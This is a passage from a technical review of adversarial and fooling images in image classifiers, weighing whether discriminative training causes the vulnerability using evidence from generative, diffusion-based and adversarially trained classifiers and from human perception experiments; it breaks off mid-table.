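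Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors on unrecognisable images to linearity, which is also their explanation for adversarial examples. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the boundary, so the classifier is most confident far from its training data. By contrast, a radial basis function (RBF) unit responds only to inputs near its template.

Noise alone doesn't let an attacker choose the label. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. Adding one gradient step to the noise produced a chosen CIFAR-10 class 75.3% of the time on average, and 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class. A maxout network trained to reject noise made no errors on noise, but noise plus one gradient step still fooled it. Like LeNet, it learned to reject the kind of rubbish it had seen in training.

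They concluded that the elaborate patterns in the bred images come from the encoding, and that a network can be fooled without them. That is true for MNIST and CIFAR-10. But whatever produced the repeated buttons, they contributed to AlexNet's confidence, which fell when some of them were missing.

### The argument from discriminative training

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that the fooling images exist because AlexNet and LeNet are discriminative classifiers. A discriminative classifier assigns every possible image, even static, to one of its classes. Training penalises it only for its answers on the training images, which occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. In the rest of that space, the boundaries between classes can lie almost anywhere without affecting the loss.

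The region the network assigns to "starfish" can therefore be far larger than the area starfish photographs occupy. Confidence tends to rise with distance from the boundary, so a point deep inside the region can get 99% even when no photograph is near it. A search for high confidence leads to such points.

A model of the joint density p(x, y) would also provide p(x), which should be very low for static, so the model could discount any label it gave to such an image. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this because generative models in 2014 could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

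Goodfellow and colleagues' noise experiment helps to check the argument. A softmax's outputs must sum to 100%, so it cannot reject every class. When the researchers replaced it with separate outputs that could all be near zero, the error rate fell from 98.35% to 68%. The forced choice therefore explains some of the errors, but most remained.

The RBF network is harder for the hypothesis to explain. It also computes p(y|x) directly and has no estimate of p(x), yet noise never fooled it. Discriminative training leaves the network's answers far from the data undetermined, so those answers depend on the kind of function the network computes. Near-linear units, unlike RBF units, extend each class outward without limit. Discriminative training is therefore better described as permitting fooling images than as causing them.

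The proposed remedy also works only if the model's estimate of p(x) is accurate for static, and a generative model has no more training examples of static than a discriminative one does. The extra class in the retraining experiments is a crude substitute for p(x), because it teaches the network to judge whether an image looks more like the training data or like the rejects. Adding this class protected AlexNet against one style of reject but gave LeNet no protection.

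### Why tiny changes are a different problem

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure in a diagram. Szegedy and colleagues' altered photographs lie close to the originals, just across the nearest decision boundary, while fooling images lie deep inside a class's region and far from any photograph. A low p(x) is a natural warning sign of a fooling image, but it helps detect a slightly altered photograph only if the alteration makes the image much less probable.

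A model that knew p(x) would detect some adversarial examples. In Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary example, the second coordinate is zero in all the data, and the attack works by moving it away from zero, so the model would assign the altered input zero probability.

A different example gives the opposite result. Suppose an input is a list of 1,000 numbers, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. In class A each number averages +0.1, and in class B each averages −0.1. The two classes are equally common. A single number says almost nothing about the class, since it is positive in 54% of A's and 46% of B's. Together, though, the numbers are very informative. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds of A against B is

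ln [p(x|A) / p(x|B)] = 0.2 · Σᵢ xᵢ

The ideal classifier therefore adds the numbers and answers "A" if the total is positive. For class A, the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √1000, or about 31.6. Zero is 3.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the total is negative about 0.08% of the time.

If we subtract 0.2 from every number in an input from class A, each number averages −0.1 and still has a standard deviation of 1, which is exactly the distribution of class B. The change is only a fifth of each number's standard deviation, but the ideal classifier now labels the input "B" 99.92% of the time.

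A perfect generative model would do the same, because it would use the true p(x|A) and p(x|B), as the ideal classifier already does. No test that looks only at the input, including one based on p(x), could tell the shifted inputs from ordinary members of B, because the two have the same distribution.

Even half the shift is enough to do serious damage. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives the general formula for two such classes. If their means are a distance Δ apart and the standard deviation is σ, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve against an attacker with an L2 budget of ε is

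Φ((−Δ + 2ε) / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here Δ is 0.2 × √1000, or 6.3. With ε at half that distance, which is 0.1 per number, the formula gives 50%, the same as guessing. The half-shifted inputs lie between the classes, where one might expect p(x) to drop. But ln p(x) falls by only about 2.4 on average, while it varies among ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of about 22.

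One can object that the shifted input really is a B, because only the distributions determine its label in this example, whereas an adversarial example has to keep the label that people gave the original. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a related construction that addresses this objection. It adds one strong number to the many weak ones. The strong number is +1 or −1 and matches the class with a set probability, such as 95%, and a small change cannot reverse it. It represents a visible shape, which still indicates the original class after the attack.

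The ideal classifier still gets the attacked input wrong. With the figures above, the strong number contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, to the log odds in favour of A, but after the shift the 1,000 weak numbers contribute about 20 in favour of B. The combination isn't suspicious, because 5% of ordinary B's have a strong number that points to A. If the strong number pointed to the correct class before the attack, ln p(x) typically falls by only about 2.9.

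Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong number is right 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19% against shifts of this size. A classifier that uses only the strong number is 95% accurate with or without the attack. The theorem covers both discriminative and generative classifiers, because a classifier's robustness here depends on which numbers it uses, regardless of how it learned to use them.

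*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves a similar result for Gaussian classes of a more general shape. The ideal classifier is almost always right on ordinary inputs but wrong on at least half of the attacked ones. A classifier that first discards some input directions can stay robust.

These examples refute the general claim that a model that represents what each class looks like must resist small changes to its input, but they don't show that photographs behave like Gaussian classes. In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, no classifier is both very accurate and robust, whereas people seem to be both on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore.

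Whether p(x) would help with real images probably depends on what the attack changes. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that many attacks add patterns that do correlate with the wrong class, as in the Gaussian example, and a generative model could learn those patterns too. Nakkiran's attacks, which exploit the quirks of one network, may be more like the tilted boundary, so a good estimate of p(x) might catch them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one generative model of digits was vulnerable to attack, but a single model from 2013 is too little evidence to generalise from.

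### Measuring the region a network assigns to a class

The claim that a class's region is far larger than the area its examples occupy was a conjecture in 2014. Salvatore and colleagues set out to measure it in the 2026 study that found confident "cat" regions near every starting point. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

{x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c|x) > 0.9}

This is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. D is the number of pixel values in an image.

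They estimated its dimension from samples in two ways. The participation ratio starts from λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the variances of the samples along their main perpendicular directions, and computes

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbours method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more dimensions the samples spread over, the closer those two distances are to each other.

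The earlier figures of about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for photographs are participation ratios. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

A simple model shows why dimension could matter for attacks. If a set has d dimensions in a space of D, the squared distance from a random point to the set averages 1/6 for each of the D − d remaining directions. For d = 10 and D = 3,072, the total is about 510. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as an ellipsoid of realistic size and found that the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid came to fill every dimension. The distance falls as the simple model predicts, but it remains far above the squared distance that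 an attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover, which is at most about 3.

They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from the ordinary one with 0% robust accuracy to some of the most robust on RobustBench. More robust networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and a search starting from noise had to travel further to reach them. The manifolds of the most robust network still had a participation ratio of about 250.

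The samples from most networks looked like noise, even those from a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21%. For a network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimension (participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80) looked like a horse, a dog and a deer.

This is a problem for the argument from discriminative training. Most of the robust networks were trained adversarially, which still teaches a network p(y|x), yet their class regions have shrunk. Training on suitably altered images appears to do part of what Nguyen and colleagues hoped a model of p(x) would do.

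However, a threshold of 90% confidence picks out a more extreme set of images for robust networks than for ordinary ones, which could explain some of the difference in dimension. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test photographs, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident on the photographs they get right.

### Does the dimension depend on the starting point?

Salvatore and colleagues started every search from random noise, which may account for nearly all of the spread they measured, a participation ratio of 3,060. The same number of pure noise samples, one million, would have a ratio of about 3,063. Their result is therefore what one would expect if the search barely changed the noise before the network became confident, so it is not an independent measure of the region's shape. Searches that started from plain colours would probably have given a much lower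 ratio.

The same problem affects the link between dimension and distance. If a search moves only a short distance, its end points keep the spread of the starting noise, so their dimension is almost automatically high.

An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), avoids this difficulty. The researchers took a photograph of one class and searched for another class in a random flat slice of image space passing through it. In three dimensions, a random line will usually miss a wire but hit a large sheet, because the dimensions of the line and the sheet add up to three. In the same way, a slice with few dimensions will reliably hit a set only if that set has many. For a CIFAR-10 network with over 90% accuracy, slices with fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach 50% confidence in every class, which puts the dimension of each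 class region above 3,000. The result doesn't depend on how far the samples spread, and the researchers found that the starting point made no difference.

But Fort and colleagues found that better networks tended to have higher-dimensional regions. The dimension rose with the number of training images and the width of the network, and networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and other common distortions. Training on random labels, which doesn't help a network classify new images, lowered the dimension.

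The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measured different kinds of robustness with different methods, and most of the networks in the later study had been adversarially trained. But a low dimension alone doesn't show that a network sees as people do, since training on meaningless labels also lowers the dimension.

### Are photographs a fair stand-in for what people accept?

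Salvatore and colleagues sampled from everything the network accepts as a cat, but for people they used a collection of cat photographs, which is a different kind of set. An ordinary network is also highly confident about most cat photographs. If the researchers had sampled only those, the network's "cat" set would have had a dimension of about 10 too.

The images that people would call a cat include far more than photographs. People would still see a cat if any single pixel value changed by one step, so this set of images extends at least a little way in every direction in pixel space. It therefore has full dimension in the strict mathematical sense, as does the set that the network labels a cat.

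The participation ratio depends on which images are sampled from the set. People would still see a cat in an image 224 pixels wide and high that consisted of a cat photograph half as wide and high, surrounded by random coloured dots. If the photographs alone have a participation ratio of 20 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, these composite images have a ratio of about 500. A random sample of everything people would accept as a cat might have a higher ratio still, because there are vastly more ways to add noise to a cat than there are clean photographs of one. Nobody has drawn such a sample, because people would have to judge an enormous number of images.

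The figures for CLIP have a related problem. Salvatore and colleagues counted an image as a confident "cat" only if CLIP scored its match with the caption at 0.6 or more. Photographs of cats typically score about 0.3 and white noise about 0.25, so the threshold excludes most photographs of cats from CLIP's "cat" set.

So the gap between 10 and 3,060 overstates, by an unknown amount, how differently people and networks divide up the space of images. The samples themselves are better evidence, because an ordinary network classifies certain patches of static as cats with more than 90% confidence, and it is hard to imagine a person doing the same.

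## Experiments on generative classifiers

If networks can be fooled because they never learned what members of each class look like, a classifier that models each class should be harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 on the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model of handwritten digits. They chose it because other generative models of the time either had no usable gradient with respect to the pixels or needed a separate discriminative classifier to reach good accuracy. With a separate classifier, an attack might have fooled only that part.

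The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST test digits, but 97.5% of adversarial ones with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, and an adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model robust, though they left open whether some other form of generative training might work.

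### Deep Bayes classifiers

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, returned to the question with "deep Bayes" classifiers, which they built from variational autoencoders. These models assume that a set of hidden numbers z, which might capture the slant or thickness of a digit, combine with the label y to produce the image x. An exact calculation would have to add up the contributions of every possible z. The classifier instead draws ten values of z that suit the image under each label and computes

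p(x, y) ≈ average of p(x, z, y) / q(z | x, y)

where q is the probability of drawing that z. Dividing by q corrects for drawing some values more often than others. The label with the largest result wins.

The team built four generative classifiers, which differ in how x, y and z depend on one another, and several discriminative ones for comparison. All of them classified over 98% of clean MNIST digits correctly. For a test on photographs, the team used only the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, which the generative classifiers told apart with over 90% accuracy.

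The generative classifiers generally withstood gradient attacks better than the discriminative ones. On MNIST, two of the discriminative models failed against even the one-step attack at a budget of 0.2. Including a generative model of the images was not enough to protect one of these, which still predicted the label directly from the image and z.

However, the generative classifiers were far from secure. The table covers the one of the four that did best against PGD. It gives that classifier's accuracy under PGD, under PGD with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), and under attacks transferred from a substitute network trained to imitate it.

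| Attack on the deep Bayes classifier that did best against PGD | MNIST digits, budget 0.3 | Aeroplanes and frogs, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.78% | 65.63% |
| PGD with momentum | 4.97% | 37.60% |
| PGD on a substitute, then transferred | 66.75% | 79.45% |

All four classifiers fell below 10% accuracy on MNIST under the stronger of the two direct attacks. The experiment supports the claim that generative classifiers are harder to fool than similar discriminative ones, but not the claim that they resist attack.

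Li, Bradshaw and Sharma also used the input density p(x) to reject suspicious images, with a threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean training images. On MNIST this caught attacks with budgets of 0.3 or more, which visibly distorted the digits. On images of aeroplanes and frogs it missed attacks with a budget of 0.1, even though the changes were visible. The researchers suspect their model judged photographs badly because it compared images pixel by pixel. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector evaded detection more often but fooled the classifier less often.

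Two further findings bear on which features these models use. When the team searched for small L2 changes to the digits, most of the images that fooled the classifiers looked ambiguous, partway between the original digit and the new one. People might hesitate over these images too, in which case the images would not be adversarial examples. The researchers judged the ambiguity by eye, though, and did not test it on people. Attacks also transferred fairly well among generative classifiers but not between generative and discriminative ones, so the two kinds seem to have partly different weaknesses.

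Schott and colleagues independently found that a generative classifier resisted attacks on MNIST better than discriminative networks. Their analysis-by-synthesis model has the same structure as one of the deep Bayes classifiers but searches much more thoroughly for a good z. For every label, it tries thousands of random values and then improves its estimate over tens of optimisation steps. In effect, this measures how closely the model can reproduce the image as a 0, as a 1, and so on. The deep Bayes classifier with this structure kept only 5.52% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, so any greater robustness in Schott's model would have to come from the search or from differences in training. The search also takes a lot of computation and makes the model's gradient hard to compute.

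### Why photographs are harder to model

Generative classifiers were much less accurate when classifying images into all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Two of the deep Bayes classifiers got less than 50% of clean images right. PixelCNN++, a much deeper generative model, got 72.4%, while VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network, got 93.59%.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* summarises an explanation from Fetaya and colleagues, that a model trained to maximise the likelihood of images may make little use of the class label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, and even a good generative model needs thousands of bits to describe one. Knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can shorten that description by at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on average. A model can therefore raise the likelihood more by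 predicting the texture of grass slightly better than by learning to distinguish a cat from a dog. Small errors in the estimated likelihoods can also be larger than the difference in likelihood between classes.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma gave a generative classifier the internal features of VGG16 instead of raw pixels. With features from a middle layer, it labelled about 90% of clean images correctly and resisted L-infinity attacks much better than VGG16 alone. With features from a late layer, it was only about as robust as a discriminative classifier built on the same features. The generative objective therefore helped only when the features still contained much of the original image.

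### How a diffusion model classifies

Diffusion models, which power many image generators, made generative classification of photographs more practical. To train one, researchers take an image x, add random noise ε, and have the network predict the noise from the result:

xₜ = √αₜ · x + σₜ · ε

The step t sets the proportion of noise in the image, from almost none to almost all. A class-conditional model also receives the label y and can generate an image of that class by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

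The same training error can serve as a classifier. Researchers add noise to the image, ask the model to predict that noise under each candidate label, and choose the label with the lowest error. A model told to expect a cat should be better at cleaning up a noisy cat than one told to expect a lorry. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, write the error for label y as

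E(y) = average over ε and t of wₜ · ‖εθ(xₜ, t, y) − ε‖²

where εθ is the network's prediction and wₜ is a weight for each noise level. Up to a small constant, −E(y) is a lower bound on ln p(x|y). If the bound is tight and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = exp(−E(y)) / Σₖ exp(−E(k))

For example, if the error is 102.0 for "cat" and 103.1 for "dog", and these are the only labels, "cat" gets a probability of 75%.

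Diffusion classifiers are slow because they process many noisy copies of the image for every label. *Your VAR Model* reports that, on 100 ImageNet classes, a diffusion classifier needed about 415,000 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50.

Chen and colleagues also analyse an ideal diffusion model, one with the lowest possible error on a given set of images. It predicts the noise by taking a weighted average over the stored images of a class, with more weight on those closest to the input. The resulting classifier chooses the class whose stored images are closest to the input, and Chen and colleagues show that it can resist all the usual kinds of attack.

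The ideal model in this analysis is robust, unlike the perfect generative model in the earlier two-Gaussian example, because its stored set includes the test images. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of at most 1.74, so the nearest stored image will usually be the clean original, with the correct label. A real model has to generalise from the training images, and the analysis does not show that such a model will be robust.

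### Why a classifier can seem more robust than it is

Many defences based on diffusion models add random noise when they classify an image, so the gradient differs every time an attacker computes it. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to one pixel averages 1 across runs, with a standard deviation of 10. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, but an average over 100 runs gives it 84% of the time, and an average over 1,000 runs 99.9%. Researchers call this averaging expectation over transformation (EOT). Without it, an attack can fail because it moved in the wrong direction, even though a small change to the image would fool the classifier.

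Gradients that are hard to compute cause a similar problem. A defence may run a large network dozens of times for each image, and computing the exact gradient requires backpropagating through every run. Attackers with limited memory use approximations. For example, they might run the whole defence to get its prediction but compute the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the image unchanged. If the approximation is poor, the attack is weak and the measured robust accuracy is too high.

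Chen and colleagues re-evaluated DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Using the exact gradient and a suitable step size, they reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.29% to 44.53% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and from 80.60% to 75.59% at an L2 budget of 0.5. They observed that the attack could not make the diffusion model output an image of another class. However, some of the perturbation remained after the cleaning step, and that was enough to fool the discriminative classifier. This gives the hypothesis some support, since the generative part did not fail.

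*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes, 2025) needs a more severe correction. They froze a diffusion model trained without labels and trained a small classifier on its internal features. One version reportedly scored 46% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while an ordinary network scored zero. But the same version scored only 33.4% under APGD, an improved form of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as any single attack it includes, so the higher figure was a sign that something was wrong with the test.

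In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) attacked this version again using EOT, and its accuracy fell from 46.0% to 17.3%. They also trained a linear classifier on diffusion features with the added noise held fixed, so that randomness could not hide the gradient. This classifier resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Yagoda and colleagues had said that their models were less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, and presented the method mainly as an alternative that needs less computation.

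Attacks that do not use the gradient are another way to check whether a misleading gradient is protecting a classifier. If it is, they should beat attacks that follow the gradient. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tried an attack that estimates slopes from the classifier's outputs. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, it left their best classifier with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 29.7% under PGD, so misleading gradients probably do not explain the deep Bayes results. However, this check cannot show that PGD was the strongest attack, and adding momentum to PGD did far more damage.

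In *Generative Robust Classification*, Yin (2022) notes that the usual attack, which raises the cross-entropy loss, works poorly on generative classifiers. He instead raised the score of each wrong class separately and kept the most successful result.

### Diffusion classifiers under attack

The strongest result for a generative classifier on photographs comes from Chen and colleagues. Their robust diffusion classifier first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the model, then compares the noise-prediction errors for each label. On CIFAR-10, it kept 75.67% accuracy under adaptive attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 4.77 percentage points above the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. Its lead exceeded 30 points for kinds of attack that were not used to train those networks.

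Chen and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their classifier with gradients from methods designed for it, including exact gradients. The gradients varied very little between runs, so randomness is unlikely to have hidden a successful attack. But Chen and colleagues were testing their own defence, and RobustBench, the main public ranking, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation at test time, as this classifier does, because adaptive attacks have often broken them.

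The lead over adversarial training has also narrowed. Huang and colleagues trained a network that labels 95.13% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 72.03% at the same budget. The network needs one pass per image, whereas a standard diffusion classifier needs many passes for each label.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports an even higher figure, 79.52% for a diffusion classifier under AutoAttack, but the attack images were made to fool a ResNet-50. The deep Bayes experiments showed that such transferred attacks can be much weaker than direct ones. In the 2024 test, JEM, a generative classifier that models images and labels jointly, scored only 10.13%, which shows, as the MP-DBM did, that a generative classifier can be very fragile.

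A guarantee of robustness would be better evidence than the result of any attack. Researchers have combined diffusion classifiers with randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. If the vote is clear enough, no change below a certain L2 size can reverse it. But randomised smoothing works with any classifier that can label noisy images, including a discriminative one, so such a guarantee does not show that the generative objective makes the classifier robust. Huang and colleagues add that defences with guarantees often have lower measured robustness than adversarially trained networks or need much more computation.

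### Shapes, shortcuts and human errors

A classifier could resemble people in other ways even if attacks still fool it. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) compared generative classifiers with people in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*. One measure was shape bias, which is how often a classifier chooses shape over texture when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always choose the shape. Diffusion classifiers showed a similar preference, according to the summary in *Your VAR Model*.

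Another measure was error consistency, which asks whether two observers make mistakes on the same images more often than their accuracy alone would predict:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the images. If they instead agree on 84%, their error consistency, κ, is 0.5. Huang and colleagues describe the error consistency between diffusion classifiers and people as high, and Golan and colleagues found that generative models best predicted human judgments.

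These are similarities in the answers that people and models give to unattacked images. Li, Kumar and Pathak point out that these models' preference for shape might come from the large amounts of extra data they learned from, or from the noise used in diffusion training. They therefore trained all their own models from scratch and measured how well the models avoided shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group or on data from a new source, depending on the dataset.

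| Dataset | Ordinary discriminative training | Best of three methods against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (backgrounds hint at the type of bird) | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (gender hints at hair colour) | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images from other regions and years) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
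| CivilComments (online comments, some of them toxic) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Their explanation is that a discriminative network that can label most training examples from the background soon has almost no loss left on them, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative model can always describe the image better, so it keeps learning about both the bird and the background. Consistent with this, the size of the training gradient on typical CivilComments examples quickly fell towards zero for the discriminative model but rose slightly for the generative one.

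Li, Kumar and Pathak also found limits to generative classifiers in a simple artificial task with one reliable feature, one shortcut and many irrelevant features. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, a generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 examples. When they made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted data. Generative training favours features that consistently match the label, which helps only if those are the features people want the model to use.

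A classifier that avoids shortcuts may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Li, Kumar and Pathak ran no such attacks, and they cite earlier work which found that adversarial robustness does not carry over to natural changes in the data. A background is a visible pattern that stops predicting the label when the data change, but a non-robust feature may predict the label on every ordinary photograph, so generative training would not teach a model to ignore it.

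### Separating the objective from noise, size and data

Diffusion classifiers differ from ordinary networks in several ways at once. They learn p(x|y) and train on noisy images, they are often much larger, and some are trained on far more data.

Model size does not seem to explain why the generative classifiers relied less on shortcuts. Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative image classifier had 395 million weights, compared with 26 million for the discriminative ResNet-50, but larger discriminative networks did no better than the ResNet-50. On CivilComments, they trained the same text network on the same data with different objectives. Accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% when the network learned p(y|x), 35.4% when it also learned p(x), and 61.4% when it learned p(x|y), although learning p(x|y) reduced overall accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. The text models predicted one word or word fragment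 at a time and did not train on noisy inputs, so the improvement must have come from the generative objective.

*Your VAR Model* reports contrary evidence from a comparison of image classifiers. It tests a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which turns a picture into discrete codes at several scales and predicts each scale from the coarser ones. The model is generative but doesn't learn by removing noise. The researchers compared it with other ImageNet classifiers on ordinary photographs, sketches, and ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify.

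| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, discriminative | 91.90% | 45.5% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16, discriminative | 94.20% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion, generative | 90.30% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| Improved VAR, generative | 89.32% | 34.0% | 10.0% |

Only the diffusion model did unusually well on sketches, so the researchers say its robustness comes from noise in training, not from the generative objective. Both generative models beat the ResNet on ImageNet-A, but ResNets are a poor baseline there because the photographs were chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them.

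The VAR model's weakness may also come from its codes. When the researchers added slight noise to the features from which the model computes its codes, 69% of the codes changed, although the picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 40.4%, even though the model had not trained on noise. The researchers also fine-tuned the model to separate the classes more sharply, which raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 83.30% to 88.68% but lowered it on sketches to 34.8%.

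Huang and colleagues tested the effect of noise separately from that of the training objective, in an experiment that included attacks. They adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier while encouraging its internal features to match those of a frozen diffusion model. This raised its robust accuracy from 63.35% to 64.09%. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify equally noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the original 63.35%, so noise alone was not enough. On ImageNet, training collapsed when they used features from a model that had learned to fill in hidden patches without added noise. These results suggest that the benefit comes from combining noise with a generative objective, but it is less than one percentage point, and the final classifier is still discriminative.

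Generated training images make a larger difference. Huang and colleagues list a network whose robust accuracy rose from 63.35% with one million generated images to 67.31% with 20 million, though it also trained for longer. The images came from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, so they added no new real photographs. A discriminative network can evidently become more robust by training on a generative model's output.

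When both kinds of classifier are trained on adversarial examples, the objective seems to matter less. Yin trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, each to distinguish one class from altered images of the others, and treated their outputs as estimates of p(x|y). At an L2 budget of 0.5, this generative classifier had a robust accuracy of 72.27%, compared with 70.17% for an adversarially trained discriminative network of similar total size. It was less accurate on clean images, at 88.12% compared with 90.83%. Yin reports a larger advantage when the attacks are larger than those used in training.

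Even this small lead is uncertain. Yin's attack raises the score of a wrong class but is not designed to lower the score of the correct one, so a better attack might erase the lead. His networks are also trained to tell classes apart, which makes them less purely generative than a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a classifier that started from a diffusion model's weights. Its robust accuracy was 55.76%, compared with 55.27% for a conventional network.

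If the hypothesis is right, replacing discriminative training with generative training should remove most of the vulnerability. The MP-DBM and deep Bayes results on digits contradict this, because the models were accurate on clean images but still failed under strong attacks. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but adversarially trained discriminative networks come within a few points of its robust accuracy. The deep Bayes classifiers did better than their discriminative counterparts, so discriminative training may contribute to the vulnerability, but it cannot be the whole cause.

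## Experiments in which people judge adversarial images

The experiments described so far mostly tested networks, and researchers assumed how people would answer. People still see a bus in the photograph that AlexNet labels an ostrich, but the altered pixels might influence them too weakly to change that answer. Researchers test for such an influence by either showing the image so briefly that people make mistakes or asking a question that people can't answer just by recognizing the object.

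### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns, and the person pressed one of two buttons to say which class the photograph showed. Such a short exposure leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, so it should process the photograph more like an image network does.

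The researchers could not compute gradients for a person's visual system, so they relied on images made to fool networks also affecting people. They altered each photograph to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture roughly as the eye does. The altered images fooled two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time. As a control, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the object. The flipped perturbations changed the two networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

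People made more errors on the adversarial images than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points. They give a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) of 0.66, though the formula that fits their later experiments would give 0.47. Most participants, but not all, were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the controls: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables.

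More errors could mean only that the perturbation hid something useful, such as the shape of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which both answers were wrong. They might alter an aeroplane towards "dog" and make people choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only hid useful details, people would choose each answer half the time. People instead chose the attack's target significantly more often in all three groups. This bias was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

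Elsayed and colleagues say that the same images generally do not fool people who have unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time with the cat and dog images, and found error rates of 13.5% on the adversarial images and 8.9% on the controls (d = 0.45). They accept that part of the original effect may come from perturbations that cover important details. The aeroplane test is therefore better evidence than the error rates that people and classifiers share a sensitivity.

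### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone used images that other researchers had made to fool networks, without considering human vision. They set no time limit. They told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. In Experiment 3b they instead asked, "What is this?" They recruited 200 people for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the eighth.

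The table gives the number of people left after exclusions and two measures of agreement. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) to calculate the average share of images on which a person matched the machine.

| Experiment | Images and choice | People | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
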